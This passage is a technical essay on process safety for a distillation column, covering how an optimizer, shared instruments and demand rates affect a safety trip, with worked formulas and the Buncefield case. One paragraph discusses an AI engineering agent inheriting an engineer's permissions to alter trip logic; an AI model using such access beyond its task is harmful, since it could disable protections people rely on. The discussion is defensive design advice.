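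Control and safety also need to be separated on the network. The industrial security standard IEC 62443 groups equipment with similar security needs into zones and controls the traffic between them. An integrated platform can give the SIS its own zone behind a firewall, but a common controller puts control and safety in the same zone. A shared workstation weakens this separation because it needs access to both zones. The optimizer's server belongs outside the safety zone, with firewall rules that let it receive trip data from the zone but not send anything into it.

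A data diode would enforce that rule more firmly than a firewall, but operators could no longer send bypasses and resets over the same link, so the plant would need wired switches or a dedicated safety workstation for them.

### Virtualized controllers and AI agents

Virtualized controllers make these boundaries harder to see. They are control programs that run on general-purpose servers instead of dedicated hardware, so the column's pressure controller and its optimizer could run on the same machine. A drawing might show them as two controllers even though a single hardware fault would stop both. If the trip logic also ran on that machine, the plant would in effect have a common controller.

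The rules have not changed to reflect this. In February, IEC (2026) still listed the 2016 edition of IEC 61511 as current. Standards Norway's *NORSOK I-002* (2021), which covers control systems for oil and gas facilities, is written so as not to rule out near-future technology. A company may therefore be free to virtualize its BPCS, but it still has to show that a failure of the shared server cannot compromise the SIS.

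An AI agent that does engineering work could gain access to the trip logic through the workstation. Markussen and colleagues expect AI to write source code for control systems, and they warn that suppliers may come to rely on such tools so much that human checking becomes too weak. An agent working under an engineer's account on a shared workstation would have all of that engineer's permissions, possibly including permission to change the trip logic. The agent should have its own account with no write access to the SIS. The physical switch adds protection because an agent cannot turn it.

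Marszal predicted in December 2025 that engineering interfaces would run on mobile devices within five years, probably under Android. A wireless tablet would be harder to keep disconnected than a wired workstation.

An air gap does not prevent shared errors if the same agent drafts both programs. Suppose the agent misreads the range of the column's pressure transmitters and writes that error into both the pressure controller and the trip. An engineer who carries the trip program across the gap by hand transfers the error too. The same problem arises when one team engineers both systems. Under TR 5469, the agent would be at usage level B1 because it is a tool that generates trip logic.

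Marszal says some of the more sophisticated companies already load each new program into a spare safety controller, feed it simulated inputs and compare its outputs with the specification. For the column, this test would catch the wrong transmitter range only if someone other than the agent had worked out the expected results.

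## Sensors, networks and data shared by the optimizer and the trip

A wrong transmitter range in both the pressure controller and the trip is a common-cause failure, since one mistake disables both. Such failures can happen even when control and safety have separate controllers and workstations. They can come through a shared instrument, pipes and cables shared by separate instruments, or the data an optimizer learned from.

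### The beta factor

The beta factor (β) is the share of failures that strike redundant channels together. Suppose the example column's owners gave the trip a second complete channel, with its own transmitter, logic solver and steam valve, so that either channel alone could stop the steam. If the channels fail independently, the probability that both have a hidden fault at time t after a test is about (λt)². The average over the test interval is:

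(1/τ) ∫₀^τ (λt)² dt = (λτ)²/3

Failures that strike both channels together add β times the probability of failure on demand (PFD) of a single channel:

PFD ≈ (λτ)²/3 + β × λτ/2

The table uses the column's illustrative failure rate and yearly test. A single channel has a PFD of 0.0048.

| β | Independent part | Shared part | PFD | Improvement over one channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000031 | 0 | 0.000031 | 156 times |
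| 1% | 0.000031 | 0.000048 | 0.000079 | 61 times |
| 5% | 0.000031 | 0.00024 | 0.00027 | 18 times |
| 10% | 0.000031 | 0.00048 | 0.00051 | 9 times |

At a β of 5 percent, shared failures contribute about eight times as much to the PFD as independent failures. A third channel would lower the PFD by only about a tenth, since shared failures would disable it too. The owners would gain more by reducing β.

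Engineers could not measure β on their own column, where a 5 percent share would mean one shared failure in about 2,000 years. They have to take the figure from pooled records or from judgment. They still cannot leave it out, because *IS/IEC 61511-1* (2003), the Bureau of Indian Standards' copy of the standard's first edition, requires the PFD calculation to account for common-cause failures. Genorma's *IEC 61508-2 ED3* lists new requirements on these failures among the changes in the next edition of the general standard's hardware part.

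The guidance to the 2003 edition of IEC 61511 gives an example of the mistake these rules are meant to prevent. A safety system with redundant parts reduces risk by a factor of about 3,300. The guidance says it is incorrect to conclude that two such systems reduce it by a factor of more than 10 million, because the same people may program and maintain both and the same deposits may plug both sets of sensors. It suggests pairing the first system with a simple switch and relay instead, but warns that common causes of failure would still make the combined reduction smaller than the two factors multiplied together.

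### One pressure transmitter for control and trip

Suppose a single pressure transmitter serves both the column's controller and its trip, and it fails dangerously about 0.01 times a year, by sticking or reading low. If it sticks just below the setpoint, the controller cuts the cooling to bring the pressure up. The reading does not change, so the controller keeps cutting the cooling, and the real pressure climbs past the trip point. The trip does not activate because it receives the same stuck reading.

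A single fault in the shared transmitter has caused the excursion and disabled the trip. Excursions that the trip fails to stop therefore occur at least as often as the transmitter fails, which is 0.01 times a year. With two independent instruments, pressure control fails 0.1 times a year and the trip has a 0.005 probability of failing to respond. Unstopped excursions then occur 0.0005 times a year, a twentieth of the shared transmitter's failure rate. These figures are illustrative, and both excursion frequencies leave out the alarm and the relief valve.

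Proof tests do little for the shared transmitter, because the fault itself creates the demand.

The factor of twenty also holds only if the two separate instruments fail independently. If they are the same model on similar connections, and 5 percent of transmitter failures affect both, the shared failures add 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 a year. This doubles the total to 0.001, making separate instruments only ten times better than a shared one.

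### What IEC 61511 says about shared devices

Clause 11.2.4 allows shared devices if a control failure cannot compromise the trip. Ed Marszal says in the Kenexis podcast that the real test is clause 11.2.10, which requires a company that wants to share devices to justify doing so numerically with fault trees.

A separate post by Kenexis describes the one case that the standard specifically excludes, in which the failure of a single component both starts the hazardous event and prevents the safety instrumented system (SIS) from acting. The column's shared transmitter is one example. A control valve that also serves as the shutoff valve can be another, because if it sticks open, it may let a vessel drain and then fail to close when the trip acts.

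Even this exclusion has an exception for companies that can justify the design by analysis. Kenexis argues that the trip then becomes a continuous-mode function, meaning its failure leads directly to the hazardous event without any separate demand. The company would have to show that the dangerous failure rate of the device, and in practice of its whole loop, is lower than the tolerable frequency of the event.

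The 2003 guidance is a little more lenient because it also lets the company count the remaining independent layers. The company cannot count the alarm if it uses the same transmitter. For the column, multiplying 0.01 failures a year by the relief valve's PFD of 0.01 gives 1 × 10⁻⁴ a year, ten times the illustrative target. To meet the target, the transmitter could fail dangerously only once in 1,000 years. Under the guidance, a shared sensor is difficult to justify even at safety integrity level (SIL) 1, and plants are expected to use separate sensors at SIL 2 and above.

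Some sharing is less dangerous. Kenexis explains elsewhere that a shared signal is a problem only when one transmitter failure can both impair the SIS and create a demand on it. If the column's trip transmitter also supplies a reading that is only displayed on the operator's screen, a wrong value may mislead the operator but does not move a valve.

### How an optimizer responds to a low reading

Sending the trip transmitter's reading to the control system for display is harmless, but it can become dangerous if an engineer also adds the reading to the optimizer's inputs. If the transmitter then reads too low, the optimizer can raise the steam while the same error delays the trip. This can happen without any change to the wiring, even though the optimizer cannot write to the SIS.

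A low pressure reading can make an optimizer raise the steam flow because the column's pressure appears to be further below the optimizer's limit than it is. In an example with illustrative pressures, the column's condenser is already working at full capacity on a hot afternoon, so the actual pressure is 4.5 bar instead of the 4.0 bar setpoint. The trip point is 5.0 bar, and the optimizer may raise the steam flow as long as the pressure reading stays at or below 4.6 bar. The transmitter then starts to read 0.5 bar low, so it shows 4.0 bar.

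| | Fixed steam setpoint | Optimizer sets the steam |
|---|---|---|
| Correct transmitter | 4.5 bar actual, 4.5 bar shown | 4.6 bar actual, 4.6 bar shown |
| Transmitter reads 0.5 bar low | 4.5 bar actual, 4.0 bar shown | 5.1 bar actual, 4.6 bar shown |

With a fixed steam setpoint, the error changes the displayed pressure but does not affect the column. The optimizer treats the error as spare margin and increases the steam until that margin appears used up, by which time the actual pressure is past the trip point.

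If the trip has its own accurate transmitter, it closes the steam valve at 5.0 bar. This is an unnecessary demand on the trip, but the protection has worked. If the trip uses the faulty transmitter, it will not act until the actual pressure reaches 5.5 bar. Until then, any loss of cooling starts from 5.1 bar instead of 4.5.

A stuck transmitter is worse than one with a constant error. The reading stays at 4.5 bar however much steam the optimizer adds, so the optimizer may keep adding steam until it reaches some other limit, such as the maximum steam flow.

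Ordinary controllers also respond to bad readings. If the column had spare cooling capacity, its pressure controller would respond to a reading 0.5 bar too low by letting the actual pressure rise 0.5 bar above the setpoint. The optimizer makes more variables depend on the faulty reading, and its response moves the process toward the limit. If it divided a fixed feed among three columns, it would tend to send more to the one whose transmitter read low, because that column would appear to be furthest below its limit.

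### Impulse lines, calibration, power and data

Separate transmitters can still fail together. The Process Improvement Institute counts the taps, impulse lines, conduit and input module as part of a control loop, and two transmitters may share any of these. If both of the column's pressure transmitters are connected to one impulse line, a plug of solidified product in that line makes both readings stick.

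Using two taps helps, but Marszal points out that both can plug at the same time for the same reason if they are in the same process fluid. The 2003 edition lists the conditions designers should consider, including freezing, suspended solids, polymerization and condensation in lines that should stay dry. A cold night could freeze both of the column's lines if the same heating circuit protects them.

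A link through calibration is harder to see on a drawing. If a technician adjusts both transmitters against a reference gauge that reads 0.3 bar low, both will read 0.3 bar low and agree with each other. Using a different reference gauge for each would remove this link, and calibrating them months apart would make the error easier to notice. The separate teams and procedures that The 61508 Association recommends for integrated platforms would suit calibration too.

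A digital network also lets maintenance software change the range of a smart transmitter remotely, so one wrong batch command could alter both of the column's transmitters. The 2003 edition requires write protection on smart sensors unless a safety review permits remote changes. It also requires each field device to have its own wiring, with a few exceptions, including a digital bus that meets the integrity requirements of the safety function.

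Power is a smaller concern on this column because the steam valve closes when it loses electricity. But some trips need power to act, and a single electrical fault could disable both the controller and the trip. The 2003 edition therefore requires a way to ensure that the circuits and power supplies of such trips are intact.

Faults in some shared services can give the optimizer wrong data without affecting the trip. If the historian, the database that stores plant measurements, stops updating, an optimizer that reads from it receives an old pressure and may keep adding steam. If a time server drifts, the optimizer could match the current pressure with the steam flow from ten minutes ago. The column's trip compares a live signal with a fixed limit and needs neither service, so these faults can raise the demand rate but should leave the PFD unchanged.

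### Inferred measurements

An inferred measurement is a value that software estimates from other readings. For example, a model could estimate the column's pressure from its temperatures and flows. Whether the estimate is an independent check on the pressure transmitter depends on how the developers trained the model.

TR 5469 states that learned models "are only as good as the information used to derive the model". For example, if the pressure transmitter reads 0.3 bar low throughout the training year, the model learns to predict a pressure 0.3 bar too low. The estimate then agrees with the transmitter, which gives engineers false confidence. When a technician installs an accurate transmitter, its readings differ from the estimate, and engineers may suspect the new instrument.

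If the transmitter starts to drift only after training, the model's estimate stays roughly right because the temperatures and flows still reflect the actual pressure. This makes the model useful for detecting new faults. Frequent retraining can undo this benefit because the model learns the drift from recent data. Including the transmitter's own reading among the inputs also weakens the check.

Engineers can avoid the training problem by calculating the pressure at the top of the column from physics. The boiling temperature of a liquid of known composition determines its pressure, so the calculation needs no records from the pressure transmitter. Its accuracy depends on the thermometer and the assumed composition, but these are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason as the transmitter.

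### The Buncefield explosion

The best-known failure of two separate level instruments occurred at Buncefield, a fuel depot in Hertfordshire, England. The Competent Authority's *Buncefield* gives the British regulators' account of the causes. On the night of December 10, 2005, a pipeline was filling Tank 912 with gasoline. An automatic gauge supplied the level display in the control room and three high-level alarms. An independent switch above the alarm levels should have closed the incoming valves.

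At 3:05 a.m. the gauge stuck while the tank continued to fill. The displayed level stayed below all three alarm points, so the supervisors, who relied on the alarms, received no warning, and the switch did not act either. Gasoline was spilling from the roof vents by 5:37, and more than 250,000 liters had escaped when the vapor exploded just after 6:00. According to HSE's *Buncefield response*, over 40 people were injured and nobody died. Courts convicted five companies, which had to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs.

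The switch had a test lever that needed a padlock to hold it in its working position. The contractor's staff apparently thought the padlock was only meant to prevent tampering, and did not fit it. After a test, the unsecured lever could stay in or fall into a position that disabled the switch, creating the kind of hidden fault the test was meant to reveal.

The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, or about 50 times a year, whereas a control loop is usually assumed to fail 0.1 times a year. Most of these episodes did not threaten an overfill, but each disabled the alarms while it lasted.

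The hardware apparently did not suffer a common-cause failure, since the gauge and the switch were separate devices that failed for different physical reasons. A drawing would have correctly shown the equipment as two independent safeguards. But a safeguard that someone has left disabled has a PFD of 1, so its independence adds no protection.

The gauge and the switch were connected through the people and management responsible for them. One contractor, Motherwell Control Systems, maintained the gauge and installed the switch, and the site kept poor records of faults. The Competent Authority found that staff depended more on the switch because the gauge was unreliable, and more on the gauge because the switch was frequently disabled. A second contractor might not have prevented the accident, since the switch's manufacturer had not explained what the padlock was for and another installer could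 easily have made the same mistake.

### Deviation alarms and diverse instruments

Comparing the gauge's reading with other data could have shown that it was stuck, since the level in a filling tank should rise. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, reports that the gauging system could raise an alarm when a tank's level did not move as the operator had specified. Staff had not set up this alarm correctly for Tank 912.

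The equivalent on the example column is a deviation alarm, which compares the control transmitter with the trip transmitter. The SIS can send its reading to the control system through an isolator, which prevents a fault on the control side from reaching the SIS. A disagreement between the two readings can reveal a hidden fault in either instrument within minutes, instead of at the next yearly test.

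Emerson's *Dual Purpose Transmitters in Safety Functions and Basic Process Control* describes a version that also switches the control loop to manual and alerts the operator with an alarm if the readings differ by more than 10 percent. If that referred to a range of 0 to 10 bar, the threshold would be 1 bar, which is too coarse to detect the column's 0.5 bar error. A tighter setting would detect it but cause more false alarms. Switching the pressure controller to manual would not stop the optimizer, so the same signal should also block any further increase in steam.

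Comparing two readings can reveal an error but not which reading is wrong. With three transmitters, the control system can use the middle value, so a single faulty instrument has almost no effect. The 2003 guidance allows the control system to use the trip's redundant sensors in this way and notes that doing so may reduce demands on the trip. The sensors can still fail together. At a β of 5 percent, this again happens about 0.0005 times a year, which is far better than with one shared transmitter but not negligible.

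Comparing instruments does not reveal an error they all share, such as a bad calibration. To catch that kind of error, the column needs diverse instruments, for example a trip transmitter from another maker or one that works on a different principle. According to the 2003 guidance, a different maker may help little if both instruments connect to the process in the same way. Giving the instruments separate taps, placed well apart, should come first.

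Using diverse transmitters means that the plant must stock more spare parts and train technicians on more equipment, and the guidance acknowledges that identical devices make maintenance errors less likely. An unfamiliar transmitter could therefore introduce more faults than it prevents. The case for having a second transmitter, whether identical or different, is much clearer. In Kenexis's experience, the extra hardware usually costs less than the analysis a company would need to justify sharing one.

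## How running close to limits changes the demand on safety trips

With its own accurate transmitter, the example column's trip can respond correctly whenever the pressure reaches 5.0 bar. An optimizer can make the pressure reach that limit less often by steadying it, or more often by running the column closer to the limit.

### Steadier control and a smaller margin

The usual business case for advanced control is that it reduces the variation in a process variable, which lets the plant move the average closer to the limit. Control Global's *Justify improved control via process economics* illustrates this with a pressure that must stay below an upper limit. The more the pressure varies, the further below the limit its setpoint has to be. McBul, of OQ Specialty Chemicals in Oman, says operators keep a "comfort zone" for this reason, and calls lower variability a prerequisite for maximizing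 production.

The first step makes demands on a trip rarer and the second makes them more frequent. A formula that Stephen Rice of Bell Labs published in the 1940s shows how the two steps balance. For a variable that fluctuates randomly around a steady average, with the bell-shaped spread of a Gaussian distribution, it gives the number of upward crossings of a level per year:

N = n₀ e^(−k²/2)

Here n₀ is the number of times a year the variable rises through its average, and k is the distance from the average to the level, measured in standard deviations. The exponential is the height of the bell curve at that level relative to its peak. It appears because the rate at which the variable crosses a level is proportional to the time it spends near that level.

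Suppose the column's pressure goes through about one cycle an hour, or 8,760 a year. Its standard deviation is 0.2 bar, and its average is 4.0 bar, five standard deviations below the trip point. The figures in the table are illustrative, and the table's last column assumes that the pressure rises at 0.1 bar a minute after a loss of cooling.

| Operation | Standard deviation | Margin to the trip | k | Crossings a year | Time to the trip |
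|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original control | 0.2 bar | 1.0 bar | 5 | 0.03 | 10 minutes |
| Better control, same average | 0.1 bar | 1.0 bar | 10 | practically none | 10 minutes |
| Better control, half the margin | 0.1 bar | 0.5 bar | 5 | 0.03 | 5 minutes |
| Better control, slightly closer still | 0.1 bar | 0.4 bar | 4 | 2.9 | 4 minutes |

If the owners keep the average at 4.0 bar, better control nearly eliminates demands from ordinary fluctuation. If they use the better control to halve the margin, crossings occur about once in 30 years, as before. Moving the average another 0.1 bar closer makes crossings 90 times as frequent. An error in the standard deviation has an equally large effect. If its true value in the third row were 0.125 bar instead of 0.1, k would be 4 and there would be 2.9 demands on the trip a year.

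### Why large excursions are more common than the formula predicts

Real process variables usually have heavier tails than a Gaussian distribution, so large deviations are more common. One reason is that their variability changes over time. Suppose the column's standard deviation is 0.1 bar for 99 percent of the year but 0.2 bar for the other 1 percent, about 88 hours of storms, feed changes and equipment trouble. An engineer who calculated a single standard deviation for the whole year would get 0.101 bar and predict about 0.05 crossings a year with a 0.5 bar margin. There would actually be about 3.9, almost all during those 88 hours.

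Another reason is that a controller can run out of capacity, as the column's pressure controller does when the condenser reaches its maximum on a hot afternoon. The pressure then moves much more freely than the year's data suggest. The column spends more time in this condition when an optimizer saves money by running it close to the condenser's capacity.

The tail can also be lighter than Gaussian. If a separate controller cuts the steam increasingly hard as the pressure approaches the trip point, large excursions may be rarer than the formula predicts. The formula doesn't show how heavy the tail is, so the owners need to look at how the column behaved on its worst days.

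Some demands have little to do with random fluctuation. Suppose operators switch cooling pumps four times a year, and each switch briefly raises the pressure by 0.7 bar. If the pressure averages 4.0 bar, it peaks at 4.7 during a switch and the trip does not act. At an average of 4.5 bar, every switch would take the pressure past the trip point, adding four demands a year unless the new controller also handles the switch better. Steadier control on ordinary days is weak evidence that it would handle pump switches better.

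### Less time for the operator

Halving both the variation and the margin leaves Rice's crossing rate the same, but it halves the time available after a real failure. Pressure rising at 0.1 bar a minute takes 10 minutes to use up a 1 bar margin and 5 minutes to use up a 0.5 bar margin. A higher boiling rate would shorten both times.

The operator has only part of this time, because the alarm has to be set far enough above the average to avoid constant false alarms. With the alarm three standard deviations above the average, ordinary fluctuation would set it off about 97 times a year. The time between alarm and trip would fall from four minutes to two. In those two minutes, an operator would have to notice the alarm, work out the cause and cut the steam early enough for the pressure to stop rising. A cautious team might not credit the alarm in a layer of protection analysis (LOPA) even with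 four minutes, and two would be very hard to defend.

Losing that credit would matter more than most changes to the trip. Demands on the trip from pressure control failures would rise from 0.01 to 0.1 a year, and the resulting ruptures would use up half of the column's target.

### From demand rate to accident rate

Multiplying the demand rate by the trip's probability of failure on demand (PFD) gives the right rate of hazardous events only while demands are rare. King, in *SIL Determination and High Demand Mode*, gives the example of a trip that fails dangerously 0.04 times a year and is tested yearly, which gives it a PFD of 0.02. With 100 demands a year, the multiplication gives two hazardous events a year, which cannot be right because the trip fails dangerously only once in 25 years on average.

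The correct rate follows from what happens to a single hidden fault. Suppose the fault appears at time s after a proof test, with the next test due at time τ. It causes a hazardous event only if a demand arrives in the remaining time, τ − s. If demands arrive at random at a rate D, the probability of this is 1 − e^(−D(τ−s)). Faults appear at a constant rate λ, so the average over the test interval is:

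H = (1/τ) ∫₀^τ λ[1 − e^(−D(τ−s))] ds = λ[1 − (1 − e^(−Dτ))/(Dτ)]

When Dτ is small, the square bracket is approximately Dτ/2, so the rate H is D × λτ/2, the familiar product of demand rate and PFD. When Dτ is large, the bracket approaches 1 and H levels off at λ, because a demand reveals nearly every fault before a test does. The table shows the results of both formulas for the column's trip, using its illustrative failure rate of 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and a yearly test. The last column is based on the assumption that the relief valve fails to open once in 100 times.

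| Demands a year | Demand rate × PFD | Full formula | Average time between failures to stop an event | Ruptures a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00048 | 0.00047 | about 2,100 years | 4.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 0.0048 | 0.0035 | about 280 years | 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 12 | 0.058 | 0.0088 | about 110 years | 8.8 × 10⁻⁵ |

Only the first row meets the column's target of 1 × 10⁻⁵ ruptures a year. Meeting it requires no more than about 0.2 demands a year on the trip from all causes combined.

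An optimizer therefore has the largest relative effect on the accident rate when the trip seldom has to act. Doubling the demands from 0.1 to 0.2 a year raises the rate by 94 percent, while doubling them from one to two raises it by 54 percent. At 12 demands a year, doubling them hardly changes the rate, and testing the trip twice as often would lower it by only 9 percent. To lower it much further, the owners would have to make demands far rarer or install a more reliable trip.

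King uses a simpler approximation, λ[1 − e^(−Dτ/2)], which he takes from the safety engineer Trevor Kletz. It treats every fault as having exactly half the interval left to run, and gives results up to about 15 percent higher than the full formula. According to Analog Devices' *Why 'Hazardous Event Rate' Matters*, the technical report IEC TR 63161 gives the same approximation. Zimmermann and Hildebrandt's *An Exact Formula for the Hazardous Event Frequency* (2024) derives a single closed-form result for low, medium and high demand.

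The full formula also assumes that the plant stays shut while technicians repair the trip. In a University of Oslo thesis, *Safety Instrumented Systems operated in the Intermediate Demand Mode*, Tveit (2015) compares this case with one in which the plant keeps running. With the plant shut, Tveit's calculated rates are within about 4 percent of the formula's and level off in the same way. With the plant running, the rates keep rising. In one case, where 1,000 demands occurred in the average time between trip failures and repairs took 1/200 of that time, each failure led to between five and six accidents.

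The formula is also inaccurate when demands depend on the weather. Suppose the column's demands come mainly on hot days around August 1. If technicians test the trip on September 1 each year, the probability that it has a hidden fault by the following August 1 is about 0.009, nearly twice the average. If they test it on June 1, the probability is about 0.0016. The owners could lower the risk considerably just by changing the date of the test.

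### Low-demand and high-demand modes

IEC 61511 separates low-demand from high-demand mode at one demand a year, although nothing physical changes at that rate. Between 0.9 and 1.1 demands a year, the column's accident rate rises by about 16 percent. According to HSE, an older edition of IEC 61508 also required that demands in low-demand mode be no more than twice as frequent as proof tests. That condition reflects the risk better, because the product Dτ determines whether multiplying demand rate by PFD gives a good estimate of the accident rate. A trip with 0.8 demands a year and a test every five years is officially low-demand, but this calculation would overstate its accident rate more than twofold.

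Moving from low-demand to high-demand mode can still be expensive. Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025), in *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions*, point out that IEC 61511 lets a low-demand trip at safety integrity level (SIL) 2 have no redundancy. In high-demand mode, a SIL 2 trip must still work after any one hardware fault. If the column's owners rely on its single-channel trip as SIL 2, the trip would no longer comply if an optimizer raised demands from 0.9 to 1.1 a year. They would probably have to add a second transmitter and a second steam valve.

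The measure of reliability may also change. For continuous mode, in which a failure leads directly to the hazardous event, the standard uses the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour (PFH). For high-demand mode it allows either PFH or PFD, and Lundteigen and colleagues note that it gives no guidance on choosing between them. The choice can change the SIL, as it does for the column's trip, which is in the SIL 2 band by its PFD of 0.0048 but just inside the SIL 1 band (10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵) by its PFH of 1.1 × 10⁻⁶.

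The demand rate can also change what a plant has to buy. King describes a drum in a flare system that operators expected to need its pressure trip about 22 times a year. The project team had assumed that demands would be rare, as in its other scenarios. Multiplying the demand rate by the trip's probability of failure on demand (PFD) led to a SIL 2 requirement, while starting from the trip's failure rate led to SIL 1 for the same target accident frequency. King argues that the second method is correct and avoids unnecessary expense. Eight of the 273 trips in the five data sets he collected were in high-demand mode.

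Lundteigen and colleagues apply the first method to a similar flare drum. As demands rise from 2 to 20 a year, the required PFD falls from 0.005 to 0.0005, and the proof tests needed rise from about 4 to 36 a year. With a target ten times stricter, 20 demands a year would require 359 tests a year, nearly one a day. They consider such a schedule unrealistic, partly because the tests would wear out the equipment, and suggest that plants combine regular tests with credit for successful responses to real demands.

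The accident rate of a redundant trip does not always rise with demand. Eisinger, Oliveira and colleagues (2015), in a conference paper with the same title as Tveit's thesis, simulated a trip with two channels. As demands became more frequent, the accident rate rose, then fell for a while, then rose again. The rate fell because a demand can reveal a fault in one channel while the other still works, so technicians can repair it before both fail. In this middle range, the PFD formula greatly overstated the accident rate, while the high-demand formula could understate it. Early repair depends on technicians checking and recording how each channel responded.

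### Comparing actual demands with the design

A plant needs to count demands to know whether its demand rate has changed. Grone (2019), in *Requirements for IEC 61511 best practice compliance*, explains that the 2016 edition of the standard made this counting mandatory. Clause 16.2.2 requires procedures for collecting data on demand rates. Clause 16.2.9 requires plants to monitor the demand rate on each trip and the causes of the demands, analyze any difference from expected behavior, and make changes where safety requires them.

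Grone, who works for the supplier Schneider Electric, gives an example from a small refinery. The design team expected a process heater's trip for low fuel gas pressure to act about once in 30 years, so they specified SIL 1. Later, budget cuts reduced maintenance of the fuel gas filter from once a quarter to once a year. The filter clogged more often, and operators recorded five low-pressure trips in five years. At one demand a year, the calculated requirement was SIL 3.

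Technicians had regularly tested every device in the safety system, and nobody had altered its design. An auditor found the problem only by checking maintenance records and redoing the calculation. An optimizer could create the same kind of problem while the system still passes every proof test.

A design may instead assume a demand rate too low for anyone to verify. exida's *The Unverifiable Demand Rate* warns that if demands exceed the assumed rate, accidents can occur at nearly ten times the tolerable frequency, even when the trip meets its reliability target. The consultancy recommends designing for at least one demand in ten years. For the column, this would mean assuming 0.1 demands a year on the trip instead of the 0.01 that follows from pressure control failures alone.

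The owners can also use a design figure of 0.1 demands a year to judge whether trips are too frequent. If the figure is correct, the chance of two or more demands in a given year is only about 0.5 percent, so two trips within a year of installing the optimizer would be a good reason to restrict it while engineers investigate. A single trip would be weaker evidence, since one or more would occur by chance in about one year in ten.

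In a podcast summary, Kenexis calls the standard's requirement to document demand rates in the safety requirements specification "ill-conceived". It seems to object to where the rate is documented, not to monitoring it. Lundteigen describes how plant information systems already record when a trip acts and how its valves respond. Collecting the data therefore need not be much work, but someone still has to find out why each trip occurred and whether the optimizer contributed to it.

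### Evidence on trips before and after

There is little evidence on whether advanced or learned control has made trips more or less frequent, and the accounts from Yokkaichi do not include trip counts. The energy savings there do not show whether trips became more or less frequent, because a plant can save energy by controlling more steadily, by running closer to a limit, or both.

Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, write that unexpected behavior by an AI controller will probably trigger the safety functions. They consider this mainly a problem of reliability rather than safety, provided that the safety functions are independent. They assume that the plant's existing controller triggers those functions no more often than is acceptable, and propose a monitor that can hand control back to it. They argue from system design and do not measure trips. Additional demands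 on the safety functions are also partly a safety problem, because the accident rate is nearly proportional to the demand rate when demands are rare.

One plant's records would seldom be enough to tell whether an optimizer had changed the demand rate on its safety trips. Suppose a column had three trips in the three years before its optimizer and six in the three years after. The demand rate appears to have doubled, but even if it had not changed, six or more of the nine trips would fall in the second period by chance about a quarter of the time. If ten similar columns together went from 30 trips to 60, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

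Smaller excursions are much more common than trips, so they reveal a change sooner. The owners could count how often the pressure comes within 0.3 bar of the trip point and measure how fast it is rising each time. If these approaches became three times as frequent after the optimizer started, the owners would know within months. Estimating the number of trips from that count would again require an assumption about the tail, so an increase is better treated as a reason to widen the margin than as a forecast.

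A fair comparison would also have to account for other changes that could reduce trips. Plants often install better instruments and retune their controllers at the same time as they add an optimizer. A mild summer could also reduce trips on a column with limited cooling. Trips per operating hour, sorted by cause and season, would be more informative than a yearly total.

### Shutdowns and restarts

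Even a trip that works perfectly creates some risk. When the column's steam valve closes, boiling stops and liquid from the trays drains to the bottom. This may upset the units that feed the column or take its products, and their own trips may have to act. Equipment cools and has to be heated again, which can strain metal and loosen flanged joints. Steam admitted too quickly to a cold line can drive slugs of condensed water along the pipe hard enough to damage it.

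During a restart, operators do much of the controllers' usual work by hand, while levels and temperatures are far from normal. Some instruments are less accurate under these conditions. An optimizer trained mostly on steady operation is unlikely to help, so the owners would be wise to leave it off until the column is steady.

On March 23, 2005, operators at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a distillation column while starting a unit after maintenance. Liquid escaped through a vent stack, the vapor ignited, and the explosion killed 15 people. That start-up did not follow a trip, but restarting after a trip can involve similar work, often with less time to prepare.

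Suppose, for illustration, that each shutdown and restart of the example column has a one in 100,000 chance of causing a serious accident. At one demand a year, restarts would add 1 × 10⁻⁵ accidents a year to the 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ ruptures in the earlier table. At 12 demands a year, they would add 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, more than the ruptures. The rupture rate levels off as demands become frequent, but the restart risk keeps growing with every trip, including false ones.

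## Nuisance trips, bypasses and overrides

Every trip of the example column stops production and leads to a restart that carries its own risk, so the people who run it have good reasons to want fewer trips. They can reduce trips by keeping the pressure lower or repairing a faulty instrument. They can also raise the trip setting, add a delay, or bypass the trip, which means deliberately disabling it, usually for a limited time. If an optimizer makes trips more frequent, people may therefore weaken a safety system that the optimizer cannot reach.

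### False trips and unwelcome real trips

Operators may use "nuisance trip" for any trip they did not want. Some are false (or spurious) trips, in which the safety function acts without a demand. For example, the trip's transmitter might fail and read 5.2 bar while the column is at 4.0 bar. Others are real: the pressure did reach the 5.0 bar trip point, even if it would have fallen again a minute later. Better instruments can prevent false trips, but preventing real ones takes steadier control or a wider margin.

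Running a column close to its trip limit can cause more false trips as well as more real ones. Suppose the trip's transmitter reads 0.5 bar high. When the column is at 4.0 bar, the transmitter shows 4.5 bar and nothing happens. If an optimizer holds the column at 4.6 bar, the transmitter shows 5.1 bar and the trip closes the steam valve.

### How voting changes the false-trip rate

Designers can make false trips rarer by installing several transmitters and having them vote. In one-out-of-two voting, either of two transmitters can close the steam valve. In two-out-of-three voting, at least two of three must read above the limit. Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, gives the rate for each arrangement. Here s is how often one transmitter fails in a way that calls for a trip, β is the beta factor for those failures, and r is the average repair time:

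one-out-of-one: s

one-out-of-two: 2s

two-out-of-three: 6(1 − β)²s²r + βs

The last formula has a factor of 6 because any of the three transmitters can fail first, and either of the other two can then fail before technicians repair the first. Such overlaps are so rare that βs is usually a good approximation.

The table uses an s of 0.05 a year, a β of 5 percent and a repair time of three days. The last column also uses a rate of 0.004 dangerous hidden faults a year for each transmitter, with yearly testing by technicians. All the figures are illustrative and cover only the transmitters, not the logic solver or the steam valve.

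| Voting | False trips a year | Average time between false trips | Transmitters' part of the PFD |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-out-of-one | 0.05 | 20 years | 0.0020 |
| One-out-of-two | 0.10 | 10 years | 0.0001 |
| Two-out-of-two | 0.0025 | about 390 years | 0.0040 |
| Two-out-of-three | 0.0026 | about 380 years | 0.0001 |

With two transmitters, the owners must choose between safety and availability. If either one can trip the column, a dangerous failure is much less likely but false trips double. If both must agree, false trips nearly disappear, but one stuck transmitter disables the trip. A third transmitter largely removes this conflict, which is why two-out-of-three voting is popular where shutdowns are expensive.

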